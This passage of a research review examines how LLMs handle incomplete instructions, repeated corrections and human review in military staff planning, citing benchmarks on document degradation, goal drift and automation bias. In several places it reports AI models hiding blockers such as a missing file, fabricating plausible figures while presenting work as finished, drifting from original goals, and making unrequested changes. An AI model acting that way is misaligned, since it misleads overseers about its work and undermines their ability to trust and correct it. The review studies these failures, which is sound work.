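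| What the instruction lacks | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The zero in the last row doesn't mean the agents disobeyed, since nobody had told them about the constraints. But the estimate beside it is low because they rarely asked. Agents may ask when they can't continue, but not knowing about a constraint doesn't stop them. For example, a model can easily draft a route up the north road without knowing that the commander wants that road for ambulances. Commanders should probably state their constraints first.

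How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked questions in 26.6 percent of runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three. An army that tests a model in one piece of software and then deploys it in another may find that it asks questions much less often.

The experiment closest to staff work involves long research reports. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions before giving the questions to three research agents, which search for documents and write a cited answer. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their answers met the user's needs less well, but their citations were as accurate as before, so a reviewer who checked only the sources could easily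 approve a report on the wrong question. Leaving out a question's scope, such as its time or place, or replacing technical terms with general ones did more harm than leaving out preferences about the answer.

### What questions cost

When Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose by only about one point. Special training works better. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in about 84 percent of all cases, vague and clear.

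Agents can also ask too many questions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents ended a clear task with a question instead of doing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 17.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro also completed fewer of the clear tasks, 81.4 percent compared with 94.2 percent.

These experiments count questions and failed tasks but don't measure the commander's time. COA-GPT could write a plan in seconds, so with a system like that most of the time goes into reading. A busy officer can answer "Does the bridge have to survive?" in a few seconds but may need a quarter of an hour to read a long plan based on a wrong guess. A few questions before the first draft are probably worth the interruption, at least while the commander is available to answer them.

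### How far this applies to military plans

Laban and colleagues expect models to do worse with instructions spread over several turns if the model has to write something new, the task has several requirements, and each requirement can change the whole answer. Translation doesn't meet the last condition, and two models translated a document about as well when they received it in instalments as when they received it all at once. A battle plan meets all three conditions. For example, moving the tanks to another road changes when they arrive, and therefore when the artillery should fire. A list of radio frequencies is more like a translation, since the model can extend it line by line.

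The general problem probably carries over to military planning, but the 39 percent figure doesn't. Most of the tasks had a single correct answer, whereas many different plans can be good enough. In Li and colleagues' tests, performance held up best on summarising documents, the task most like staff work. A commander also normally starts with an order that states a purpose, not with one vague sentence, and can reject what he doesn't like.

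Planning is harder than the experiment's tasks in other ways. Laban's simulated users knew exactly what they wanted from the start, while a commander may work it out, or change his mind, as he reads the drafts. The experiment's conversations were also fairly short. MA-Bench's longest packet alone would be roughly three times as long as the longest conversation.

Researchers could measure the loss in planning by adapting the code in Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* repository to MA-Bench. One group of models would receive the commander's guidance all at once, and another would receive it over four messages. A third would also receive it over four messages, but from an officer who could correct each draft. If the third group did as well as the first, most of the drop would be due to users not correcting drafts, and commanders who read their drafts carefully would have much less to worry about.

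## Experiments on repeated revision: what changes that nobody asked for

Even a clear and complete correction can do damage if the model also changes text that the correction didn't cover. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage in 19 models. Laban also led the experiment on split instructions, but in this study every instruction was explicit and complete. The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, came out in April 2026 and covers 52 professional fields, including Python code, accounting, crystallography, recipes and fiction.

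### Editing a document and editing it back

Checking an edited document normally takes an expert. Laban and colleagues avoided this need by making every edit reversible. In one accounting task, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it is given those files and told to merge them by date. A perfect editor would return the original ledger, so any meaningful difference is damage. Laban told VentureBeat that the model isn't told the second task undoes the first.

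Each run chains ten of these round trips, for 20 interactions. The documents are real and contain 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that it doesn't need. Each field has its own program that compares the final document with the original. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect a recipe's score, but changing it to 800 g can lower the score a lot.

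| Model | Kept after 2 interactions | After 4 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 93.5% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 90.1% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 86.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 80.9% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 29.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The best three models lost an average of about 25 percent of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Early scores predicted later ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same after two interactions, but by the end Kimi was almost 16 points ahead.

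Most models preserved Python code almost perfectly but did much worse in other fields. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 percent in only 11 of the 52 fields. Prose was harder to preserve than code, which is a concern for operation orders because they are mostly prose.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. In MA-Bench, which tests mission analysis briefs, omissions were the larger problem. A strong model's first draft may therefore leave something out, while its fifth may have every paragraph in place but a wrong grid reference in one of them.

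Laban and colleagues also gave four of the models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which the models could have used to change one line and leave the rest alone. The models scored 6 points lower on average with the tools, partly because they still tended to write files out by hand.

### One percent per draft

If Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses had been even, the share it kept in each interaction would have been:

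0.809^(1/20) ≈ 0.989

That is a loss of about 1 percent per interaction. In an order with 200 timings, grid references and other details, it would mean roughly two wrong details in each new draft. A reviewer could easily miss two, approve every draft, and have 38 wrong details after 20 interactions. (The benchmark's score isn't a simple count of details, so this only gives a sense of scale.)

About 80 percent of the total loss came from what Laban and colleagues call critical failures, round trips that lower the score by at least 10 points. For Gemini the figure was 86 percent, though 62 percent of its runs had no critical failure. Its other errors together lowered its score by less than 3 points over 20 interactions.

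So an officer is more likely to see several nearly clean drafts followed by one that is badly wrong, and by then he may have stopped reading closely. A critical failure can also be as small as a few wrong digits. VentureBeat sensibly concludes that people need to check the work throughout, not just at the end.

A second LLM may not be much help with this. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely edited documents matched the originals. On pairs of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the specialised programs' scores. LLM judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents looked right.

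### An order whose annexes must agree

Suppose the infantry in the invented bridge order crosses at 0500. The artillery annex lists 0455 as the end of shelling on the far bank, and the movement table lists 0510 as the time the tanks move forward. A stream marks the boundary between two battalions, and neither may fire across it without the other's permission. The commander types, "Delay the crossing by half an hour."

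The model might update the main text but not the artillery annex. The guns would stop firing at 0455 and the infantry would cross at 0530, giving the enemy 35 minutes to recover. Or it might update all the times correctly but move the boundary from the stream to a nearby track while rewriting the annexes. One battalion could then fire on ground where the other has soldiers.

Plan drift is a change nobody asked for, such as a moved boundary. Leaving an old time in an annex is a different mistake, because the model made the requested change but didn't carry it through the whole plan. It is hard to prevent both, since a model that changes as little as possible is more likely to miss the old time.

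DELEGATE-52 suggests that long orders will degrade most. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4 percent of a 1,000-token document but only 59.9 percent of a 10,000-token one. Adding irrelevant documents also lowered GPT-5.4's final result, from 77.8 percent to 71.5, so an officer who pastes in every intelligence report, needed or not, may be making the plan worse.

On the other hand, many of the benchmark's edits restructure a whole document, such as splitting a ledger into ten files, and these did more damage than local edits. A local change to a military plan, such as moving one battery of guns, should be easier.

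### How far to discount the figures

Twenty interactions is a lot for one plan. COA-GPT's plans went through only two rounds of correction, and the best three models in DELEGATE-52 still kept 89 to 94 percent of the document content after four interactions.

Nobody reviewed or corrected the documents between edits, so the experiment is a weaker guide to military planning if an officer actually reads each draft. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers' response to publicity about their paper, describes the benchmark as a stress test and adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking loops and specialised tools. This is plausible, but the researchers give no figures for the reduction.

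*MT-Web2Code* (2026), which tested 13 coding agents on changes to web pages over several rounds, offers some indirect support. The agents did about equally well throughout when each round started from a correct version of the page, but quality fell substantially when they had to build on their own earlier output. A staff that repairs each draft before asking for the next should therefore avoid much of the later damage, provided it finds the errors.

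In a sample of the edits, models carried out only part of the instruction about one time in six. A partial edit is easier to reverse, so the benchmark's scores may be too high.

The best reason to doubt that the 25 percent figure still holds is the age of the models tested. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, a gain of about 3.5 points a month. At that rate a model would reach 100 around November 2026. Progress usually slows near the top of a scale, so this is not a reliable forecast, but current models could well do much better. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of DELEGATE-52 on the models of late 2026.

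### Reports revised by a reviewer

DELEGATE-52 also started a new session for every edit, which resembles a plan passing between shifts or offices. But when an officer makes five corrections in one chat, the model still has his earlier messages.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested that situation. Five research agents wrote long reports with citations, and an LLM playing the reviewer then asked for one missing point at a time. The agents could see all the earlier drafts and comments. Each question came with a list of points that a good report should cover, which made it possible to count what a revision damaged:

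break rate = points the new draft covers less well ÷ points the previous draft covered at least partly

The agents made over 90 percent of the requested additions and corrections, but in doing so they damaged 31 percent of the points they had already covered. Even when the request was about formatting, they damaged 21 percent. For four of the five agents, reports covered less after the correction than before.

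Earlier corrections disappeared too. The second draft from Perplexity's agent satisfied 90 percent of the requests, but the fourth satisfied only 66 percent of all the requests made by then. An officer who looked only for his latest correction would usually find it and not know that an older one had disappeared.

Chen and colleagues tested systems from 2025, some of them built on small models. An LLM also graded every draft from scratch, so part of the apparent damage may be inconsistent grading. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that obeying the latest comment and preserving the rest of the draft are different abilities.

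Asking for several changes at once led to less damage per revision, so an officer should probably send his corrections together. Having another LLM first turn the comment into a list of specific edits lowered the break rate of OpenAI's agent from 30 to 16 percent, and handing the revision to a separate model lowered it to 11 percent. Neither method stopped the agent's citations from getting worse.

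### Editing only what the correction affects

Software can also limit which parts of a document the model sees or changes. The hard part is working out which passages a correction affects. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to map the links within a document before anyone edits it. These links include explicit references, such as "see Annex D", and cases where one passage makes sense only in light of another. When a user asks for a change, LEDGER follows the links in both directions and gives the model about 1,500 tokens of relevant text. After the edit, it checks that references and terms still agree.

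Wang and colleagues compared LEDGER with giving the model the whole document and letting it change only the target section. Across six models, LEDGER raised the average consistency score from 56 to 76 percent. The share of edits that met every criterion rose from 41 to 78 percent.

That is a big improvement, but more than one edit in five still failed. Orders may be harder to edit because their most important links often go unstated. For example, the guns stop at 0455 because the infantry crosses at 0500, but the artillery annex may give only the time the guns stop. If the map misses that link, the annex may never reach the model.

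A later system, *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is designed to prevent unrequested changes. One LLM turns an instruction into a contract for the edit, and a second LLM reviews the contract. It lists the files the model may change, how many lines it may change, and which passages must stay word for word. Ordinary software then blocks any edit that breaks the contract.

The researchers planted faults in small edits to documents written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. In a test with three editing models, no planted fault got through under a contract, while two simpler methods let through 132 and 120 faults in 180 attempts each. Git, the standard tool for merging versions of a file, reported 176 of 180 merges as clean, which shows only that the two sets of changes didn't collide, and it let through 123 faults.

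A contract could have protected the boundary along the stream, but one that allowed edits only to the main text would have stopped the model from correcting the artillery annex. A planning tool would need something like LEDGER to find everything that must change and something like RevGuard to protect the rest. Neither would detect a misreading of the commander's intent, and the contract would repeat the error.

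Corrections that remove part of a plan can also leave related instructions behind. If the commander cancels a feint at the north bridge, the supply annex may still include fuel deliveries there. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in programming. Leading models found the right file for over 92 percent of the required deletions, but deleted the exact line for under 52 percent. Standard tests rarely caught the leftover code. When the researchers added tests that failed if the old code was still there, four frontier models' success rate fell from 63.2 to 41.9 percent. It is harder to test for an old task in an annex than for old code.

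### Whether earlier restrictions survive a long session

A model can also gradually stop following the commander's restrictions even though they remain in its input. A related problem is goal drift, in which an agent gradually moves away from its original goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tracked goal drift over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and something in it pushed them towards another goal. The report also found evidence that agents become more likely to continue earlier patterns as a task goes on. After ten corrections about artillery, a planning model might likewise start treating the artillery as the purpose of the operation.

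Newer agents are less prone to goal drift, but another agent's drift can still affect them. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents managed a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, and they mostly kept to that goal under pressure. When the researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the recent agents often drifted too and didn't recover.

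This complicates the advice to start a new conversation when an old one has gone wrong. If the officer pastes in the latest draft, any drift in it carries over. A staff that begins with a small model and switches to a stronger one for the final version could have the same problem. It is probably safer to start again from the original intent and the list of corrections, and to use only the parts of the old draft that somebody has checked.

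OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. This closely resembles the case of the fuel convoys ending up on the ambulance road. OpenAI also says GPT-6 Astra is better at adding new requirements without dropping the old ones, though it is describing a product it sells.

### Corrections the model didn't make

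Sometimes the model doesn't make the requested change. *Seq@K* (2026) examined what models do after receiving feedback on a failed attempt. In coding tasks, 48 percent of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were identical to the previous one, compared with 6 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 and zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

A revision that changes the wrong thing is harder to notice than a draft that comes back unchanged. In one example from *Seq@K*, GPT-5.2 kept making the same argument about painting and AI and changed only the side job it recommended. An officer who sees new wording in the right paragraph may assume that the model has dealt with his comment.

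Models can also be too willing to make changes. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes how agents damage correct work when someone falsely tells them it contains an error. If an officer misreads the map and says the guns are out of range, the model may move a battery that was in the right place. A good subordinate would point out that the guns can reach the target.

In other cases the model cannot do what the officer asked. Suppose he types, "Adjust the artillery timings to match the new ammunition report," but nobody has uploaded the report. The model could flag that the report is missing, or it could write plausible timings from the old figures and present the annex as finished, with nothing in it to reveal the problem.

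OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the subject in a section called "Blocker Deception". The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. An army therefore can't assume that upgrading to a newer model will improve every part of the correction process.

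Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An officer might get some of the same benefit by telling the model to list anything it couldn't find or do. But planning software built on the same model may not include OpenAI's instructions.

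## Experiments on the human reviewer: who notices a wrong plan

An outdated time in an annex or a boundary moved by mistake does little harm if the officer reading the next draft catches it. Researchers have tested how well people catch such errors, but mostly with crowdworkers, students and programmers. The only military participants were cadets identifying aircraft, and nobody was under combat pressure. Officers know far more about war than crowdworkers, but they may have to review a plan when they are tired, so they could do better or worse than these results suggest.

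The participants were also mostly reviewing work on somebody else's task, with errors that the researchers knew about or had planted. A commander knows what he meant, so he should find it easier to spot a misreading. A staff officer reviewing the plan for him has less of that advantage.

### Judging a plan, then asking for another

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, had 30 people judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Participants earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. They saw two plans from each of four planners. One planner was a conventional search program that was always right. The other three were versions of a planner built on GPT-4o, and half of their plans were right.

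With the basic LLM planner, participants judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly, or 76 percent. A second version added an explanation, for example that the robot had failed to move a ball to the right room. Accuracy rose to 1.76, or 88 percent, a statistically significant increase. Trust in the planner didn't change significantly.

This is a weaker reason to have models explain their plans than it seems, because the researchers prepared the explanations by hand and stated in them whether the plan was correct. Even after reading the answer, people got 12 percent of the judgments wrong. An LLM that explains its own plan for the bridge has no correct answer to consult, and if it has misread the commander's purpose, its explanation will probably contain the same misreading.

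The third version resembled a feedback round. Participants chose the step from which the plan should be rewritten, the same model rewrote the rest, and participants then accepted or rejected the plan. On average, they judged only 1.38 out of 2 plans correctly. Their trust rose from 4.12 to 4.45 on a seven-point scale, whereas trust in the basic planner fell from 3.97 to 3.85. Neither the lower accuracy nor the rise in trust was significant, so with 30 participants these results are only suggestive.

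Chen and colleagues suspect that people who can ask for a revision expect the planner to correct itself, and so read the new plan less critically. If that's right, an officer would be least careful just after making a correction, when the revision may have damaged parts of the plan he had already approved.

### When editing made a sound plan worse

Officers can also edit a draft directly. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested direct editing with 248 participants and an assistant built on GPT-3.5, a now very old model. The assistant wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. About half the participants could add, delete, split or reword steps before the assistant carried out the plan. The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5. The assistant's original plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

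The table compares the two groups in which the assistant carried out the plan without further human help.

| Task | Plan quality, unedited | Plan quality, edited | Correct results, unedited | Correct results, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
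| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Across all groups, editing significantly lowered the quality of all three sound plans and of the repair plan. It improved only the currency plan. Editing significantly affected results for two tasks, currency and alarms, in opposite directions. He and colleagues excluded four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans, so editing may have done slightly more harm than the table shows.

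The currency plan is the most instructive. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it left out one of the transactions. The tutorial had explained this rule, and the editing screen had a button for splitting a step, but about nine in ten results were still wrong after editing. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, 80 to 89 percent said they trusted it to work.

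A reviewer can miss an omission in a military plan in the same way. If the plan says "B Company holds the far bank and keeps the north road clear", a reviewer who checks it against the commander's list will find both tasks, but will notice the problem only by asking whether one company can do both at once.

The study's measure of trust is too strict in counting trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. The flawed credit card plan produced the right result 78 percent of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was reasonable. The unedited currency plan never worked, so people's trust in it is much better evidence of misplaced trust.

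He and colleagues don't establish why people damaged good plans. Some participants may have assumed that a plan they were invited to edit must need editing. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and left people less confident in the plan. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", and leaving the plan alone was the right decision for half the tasks.

People did better when they could see what the assistant was about to do. In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants could check each action, correct results rose from 6 to 23 percent. The higher figure is still poor, but the increase suggests that some faults are easier to see in a specific action than in a general plan. A staff can check specific actions in a similar way during a wargame or rehearsal, when somebody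 has to move B Company across the map.

### How people review fluent work

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 participants as they supervised an agent on programming tasks. The agent's output was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. They ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, and some saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

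Generic checks on a military plan might cover whether every unit has a task and every annex has a date. A plan could pass both checks and still include destroying a bridge the commander wanted intact.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 participants solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip with an LLM whose answers contained planted misinformation. Participants who kept the errors out of their work tended to read the task carefully at the start, work more independently once they had verified an answer, and edit text after pasting it. Those who let the errors through tended to skip the initial reading and copy whole sections.

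Some of the second group had doubts and asked the model a follow-up question, but still accepted the misinformation. An officer who asks "Are you sure the bridge stays intact?" may likewise get a fluent assurance and stop checking. Looking at the artillery's target list would be safer. These findings are correlations, though, so making a careless reviewer read the order first wouldn't necessarily make him careful.

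Experienced professionals don't always review plans carefully either. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people, nearly all at large software companies, about reviewing the plans that coding agents write before changing a program. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time or just letting them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the change or expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line.

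That division of effort makes sense when a mistake can be undone. A commander can't redo a river crossing, so he has to do more of the checking before anyone moves.

Reviewers also could not find some faults by reading the plan. One interviewee's agent proposed a connection that was ruled out by a network restriction recorded only deep in another team's documentation. Another interviewee said some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The commander's unwritten view of how many troops the north bridge is worth is such a constraint, and only a reviewer who knows it can see that the plan breaks it.

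### Prompts that make the reviewer think

If people skim, software could make them stop and answer a question before they approve a plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts with 214 online participants. Each person reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error: one had an incorrect step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

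Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it, either from a short list or in their own words. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the planted errors.

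In the raw results, the assumptions group was the most accurate and accepted the fewest faulty plans. The what-if group did worst on both measures. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that had no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but their support for this is a comparison with the what-if prompt, which may have had no effect or even done some harm.

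Their adjusted accuracy rates, from a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks, are in exactly the opposite order to the unadjusted ones. The most likely explanation is that the model counted mistakes as successes. The last column shows what the rates would be in that case.

| Group | Adjusted accuracy, as published | If the coding is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
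| Both prompts | 42% | 58% |
| No prompt | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |

Two details support this explanation. Ghosh and colleagues describe the assumptions group's 33 percent as a reduced likelihood of *incorrect* detection, which makes sense only if a low number is good. The model's estimated accuracy is also higher on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw accuracy is lower on them. Still, the paper doesn't mention a reversal, and its significance tests for the assumptions and no-prompt groups are inconsistent with one another. Until someone corrects or repeats the analysis, the adjusted figures can't show whether listing assumptions is better than no prompt.

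A military staff might still find the exercise useful. One of 12 other participants interviewed began with only a vague impression of a draft, but the assumptions prompt led that person to notice that the AI had assumed access to information nobody had provided. In the bridge plan, asking what assumptions lie behind the shelling of the far bank could reveal the model's early guess that speed matters more than surprise.

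However, the prompt starts from steps already in the plan, so it seems less suited to finding a missing one. Ghosh and colleagues didn't design the study to compare types of error. Checking the plan against the commander's key tasks looks like a more direct way to find omissions.

Showing reviewers the requirements and assumptions behind a plan may help less than it appears to. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The time saved is valuable to a busy staff, but extra confidence without extra accuracy is a hazard, because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask a colleague to look.

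Felder and colleagues built a more demanding version for programmers, called Waypoint. It labels each assumption with the evidence for it. If the agent has no evidence, it must either plan a test or state what happens if the assumption is false. Reviewers can reject an assumption, comment on a passage or add a requirement, then send the plan back for another round. Sixteen developers each planned one software feature with Waypoint and another with an ordinary coding agent. With Waypoint, they took longer, but they reported more control and directed more of their feedback at what the software had to do and how to verify it.

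These changes in how people review are encouraging, although people who feel in control may still miss errors. A planning tool could easily use the same labels. For example, an officer who read "The bridge can carry tanks (source: none)" would know to check that claim.

### Automation bias in national security

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, worried the armed forces long before LLMs could write plans. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses air defence incidents involving the US Army and Navy, in which crews had to decide quickly whether to trust their systems.

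To measure automation bias, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from an AI or a human analyst. The bias was highest among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore leave a staff officer more trusting of AI than before.

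*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

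The cadets switched in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, compared with 23 percent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education and experience with AI may be responsible.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to take advice on it. In the untimed practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians managed 52 percent, barely better than chance. The civilians also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became much more familiar in those three years. The result is still good news for armies, but it may owe more to the cadets' skill at the task than to a course on AI.

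The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment advisers described this way were wrong as often as the others. A staff that hears a planning tool has "undergone extensive testing" should ask whether anyone tested it on plans like theirs.

Distrust can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

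Participants in the aircraft task had to identify the plane before seeing any advice, which protected them from another bias, anchoring, in which a first proposal influences later thinking. An officer who opens an AI-written draft before thinking about the problem has no judgment of his own to compare with it, so the experiment may well understate the danger for planners. The commander's separate mission analysis already partly remedies this. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers catch more errors in the machine's plan if they sketch their own first.

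### Whether reviewing wears out the reviewer

A single session can't show how reviewing AI drafts every day for a year affects an officer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the officer gets worse at reviewing. Agents produce more material than anyone can read and keep asking for approval, so people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also get less practice at the work itself and lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. One programmer interviewed by Felder and colleagues said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

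The argument builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. An officer who has never built a movement table by hand may not notice that a company can't march thirty kilometres in two hours.

Better models could make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Similarly, a reviewer used to good drafts could miss the damage in an occasional bad one, like those in the document-editing experiments.

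Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's studies and ran no experiment of their own. Much of their evidence comes from programming, essay writing and other civilian work. Some of it is also ambiguous. Felder and colleagues mention research in which developers who repeatedly saw code changes by agents came to approve more of them and comment less. That could be because of fatigue or because the code improved. Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human review. They want designers to add pauses at important decisions, and employers to rotate reviewers and keep their skills in use.

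The experiments give some reason to think this is worth the effort. Even the crowdworkers judging robot plans were right about three times in four without help, because they knew exactly what the robot had to achieve. The cadets, who were better at recognising aircraft, were harder to sway. Developers whose tool encouraged a slower review asked more about what the software had to do. An experienced officer with a clear statement of intent and an hour for the review could reasonably expect to do better than most of the people in these studies, although nobody has measured by how much.

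Feedback on results should help too, if people can tell what caused the results. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) analysed how 26 video game players commanded a simulated carrier group. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's carrier. The player had 30 seconds to decide, and a game lasted up to seven minutes. Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often changed the wrong decision or blamed the wrong adviser.

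A staff that learns only that its plan lost the wargame could make the same mistake, blaming the last correction when the cause was a guess left in from the first draft. In the robot experiment, the explanations that improved people's judgments of faulty plans named what had gone wrong. After a wargame, a staff could likewise trace the failure to a particular line of the plan, then search the saved drafts to find where that line first appeared and who approved it.

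## Observations from staff colleges, exercises and field trials

Some officers who have used LLMs for staff work, in classrooms and in the field, have written about it. Their reports describe trained planners working from realistic orders to a deadline, which the laboratory studies lack. But they are much worse as records, because the writer usually took part in the trial or helped run it, and hardly anyone counted errors or wrote down beforehand what the commander wanted. The Air Force did collect data on its trials, but the public figures come from officials' summaries.

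### Starting with the machine's plan or the staff's own

A team at the US Army War College nearly lost a wargame in July 2025 because of a plan suggested by an AI. The players, on a course for theatre army staff officers, were working through a Pacific scenario with Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the organisers initially discouraged the team from using Donovan because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. The players asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for the team's limited resources. One player still answered, "The machine said it was okay," when the team realised this thirty minutes into the game.

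Wilcox and Metcalf blame automation bias and anchoring. The remark is a clear example of automation bias. Anchoring is harder to establish, because they don't say how long a team without AI took to find the flaws in its own plan, and human staffs overlook shortages too. They also don't say whether the players had given Donovan the team's resource limits. If so, the flaw was an execution error; otherwise, one more line in the first prompt might have prevented it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

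Their other example is evidence against anchoring. On 1 July, Army strategists in training used AI to help draft a US response to a Chinese cyberattack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first one. The facilitator was bothered that the students had left out Taiwan and that the model hadn't raised it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that no amount of prompting can get such a model past the patterns in its data. But neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and nobody appears to have asked the model what the group might have overlooked. The example suggests that a model can miss the same things a staff misses, so officers shouldn't feel reassured when it raises nothing new.

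A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division worked in the opposite order at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Three officers from its staff described the exercise for West Point's Modern War Institute. The plans officer built the course of action by hand, at a map, with the commander and the operations officer. He then talked through the defence for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the discussion, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft brigade order in the Army's format. The staff completed three orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours, which left the battalions two-thirds of the available time for their own planning.

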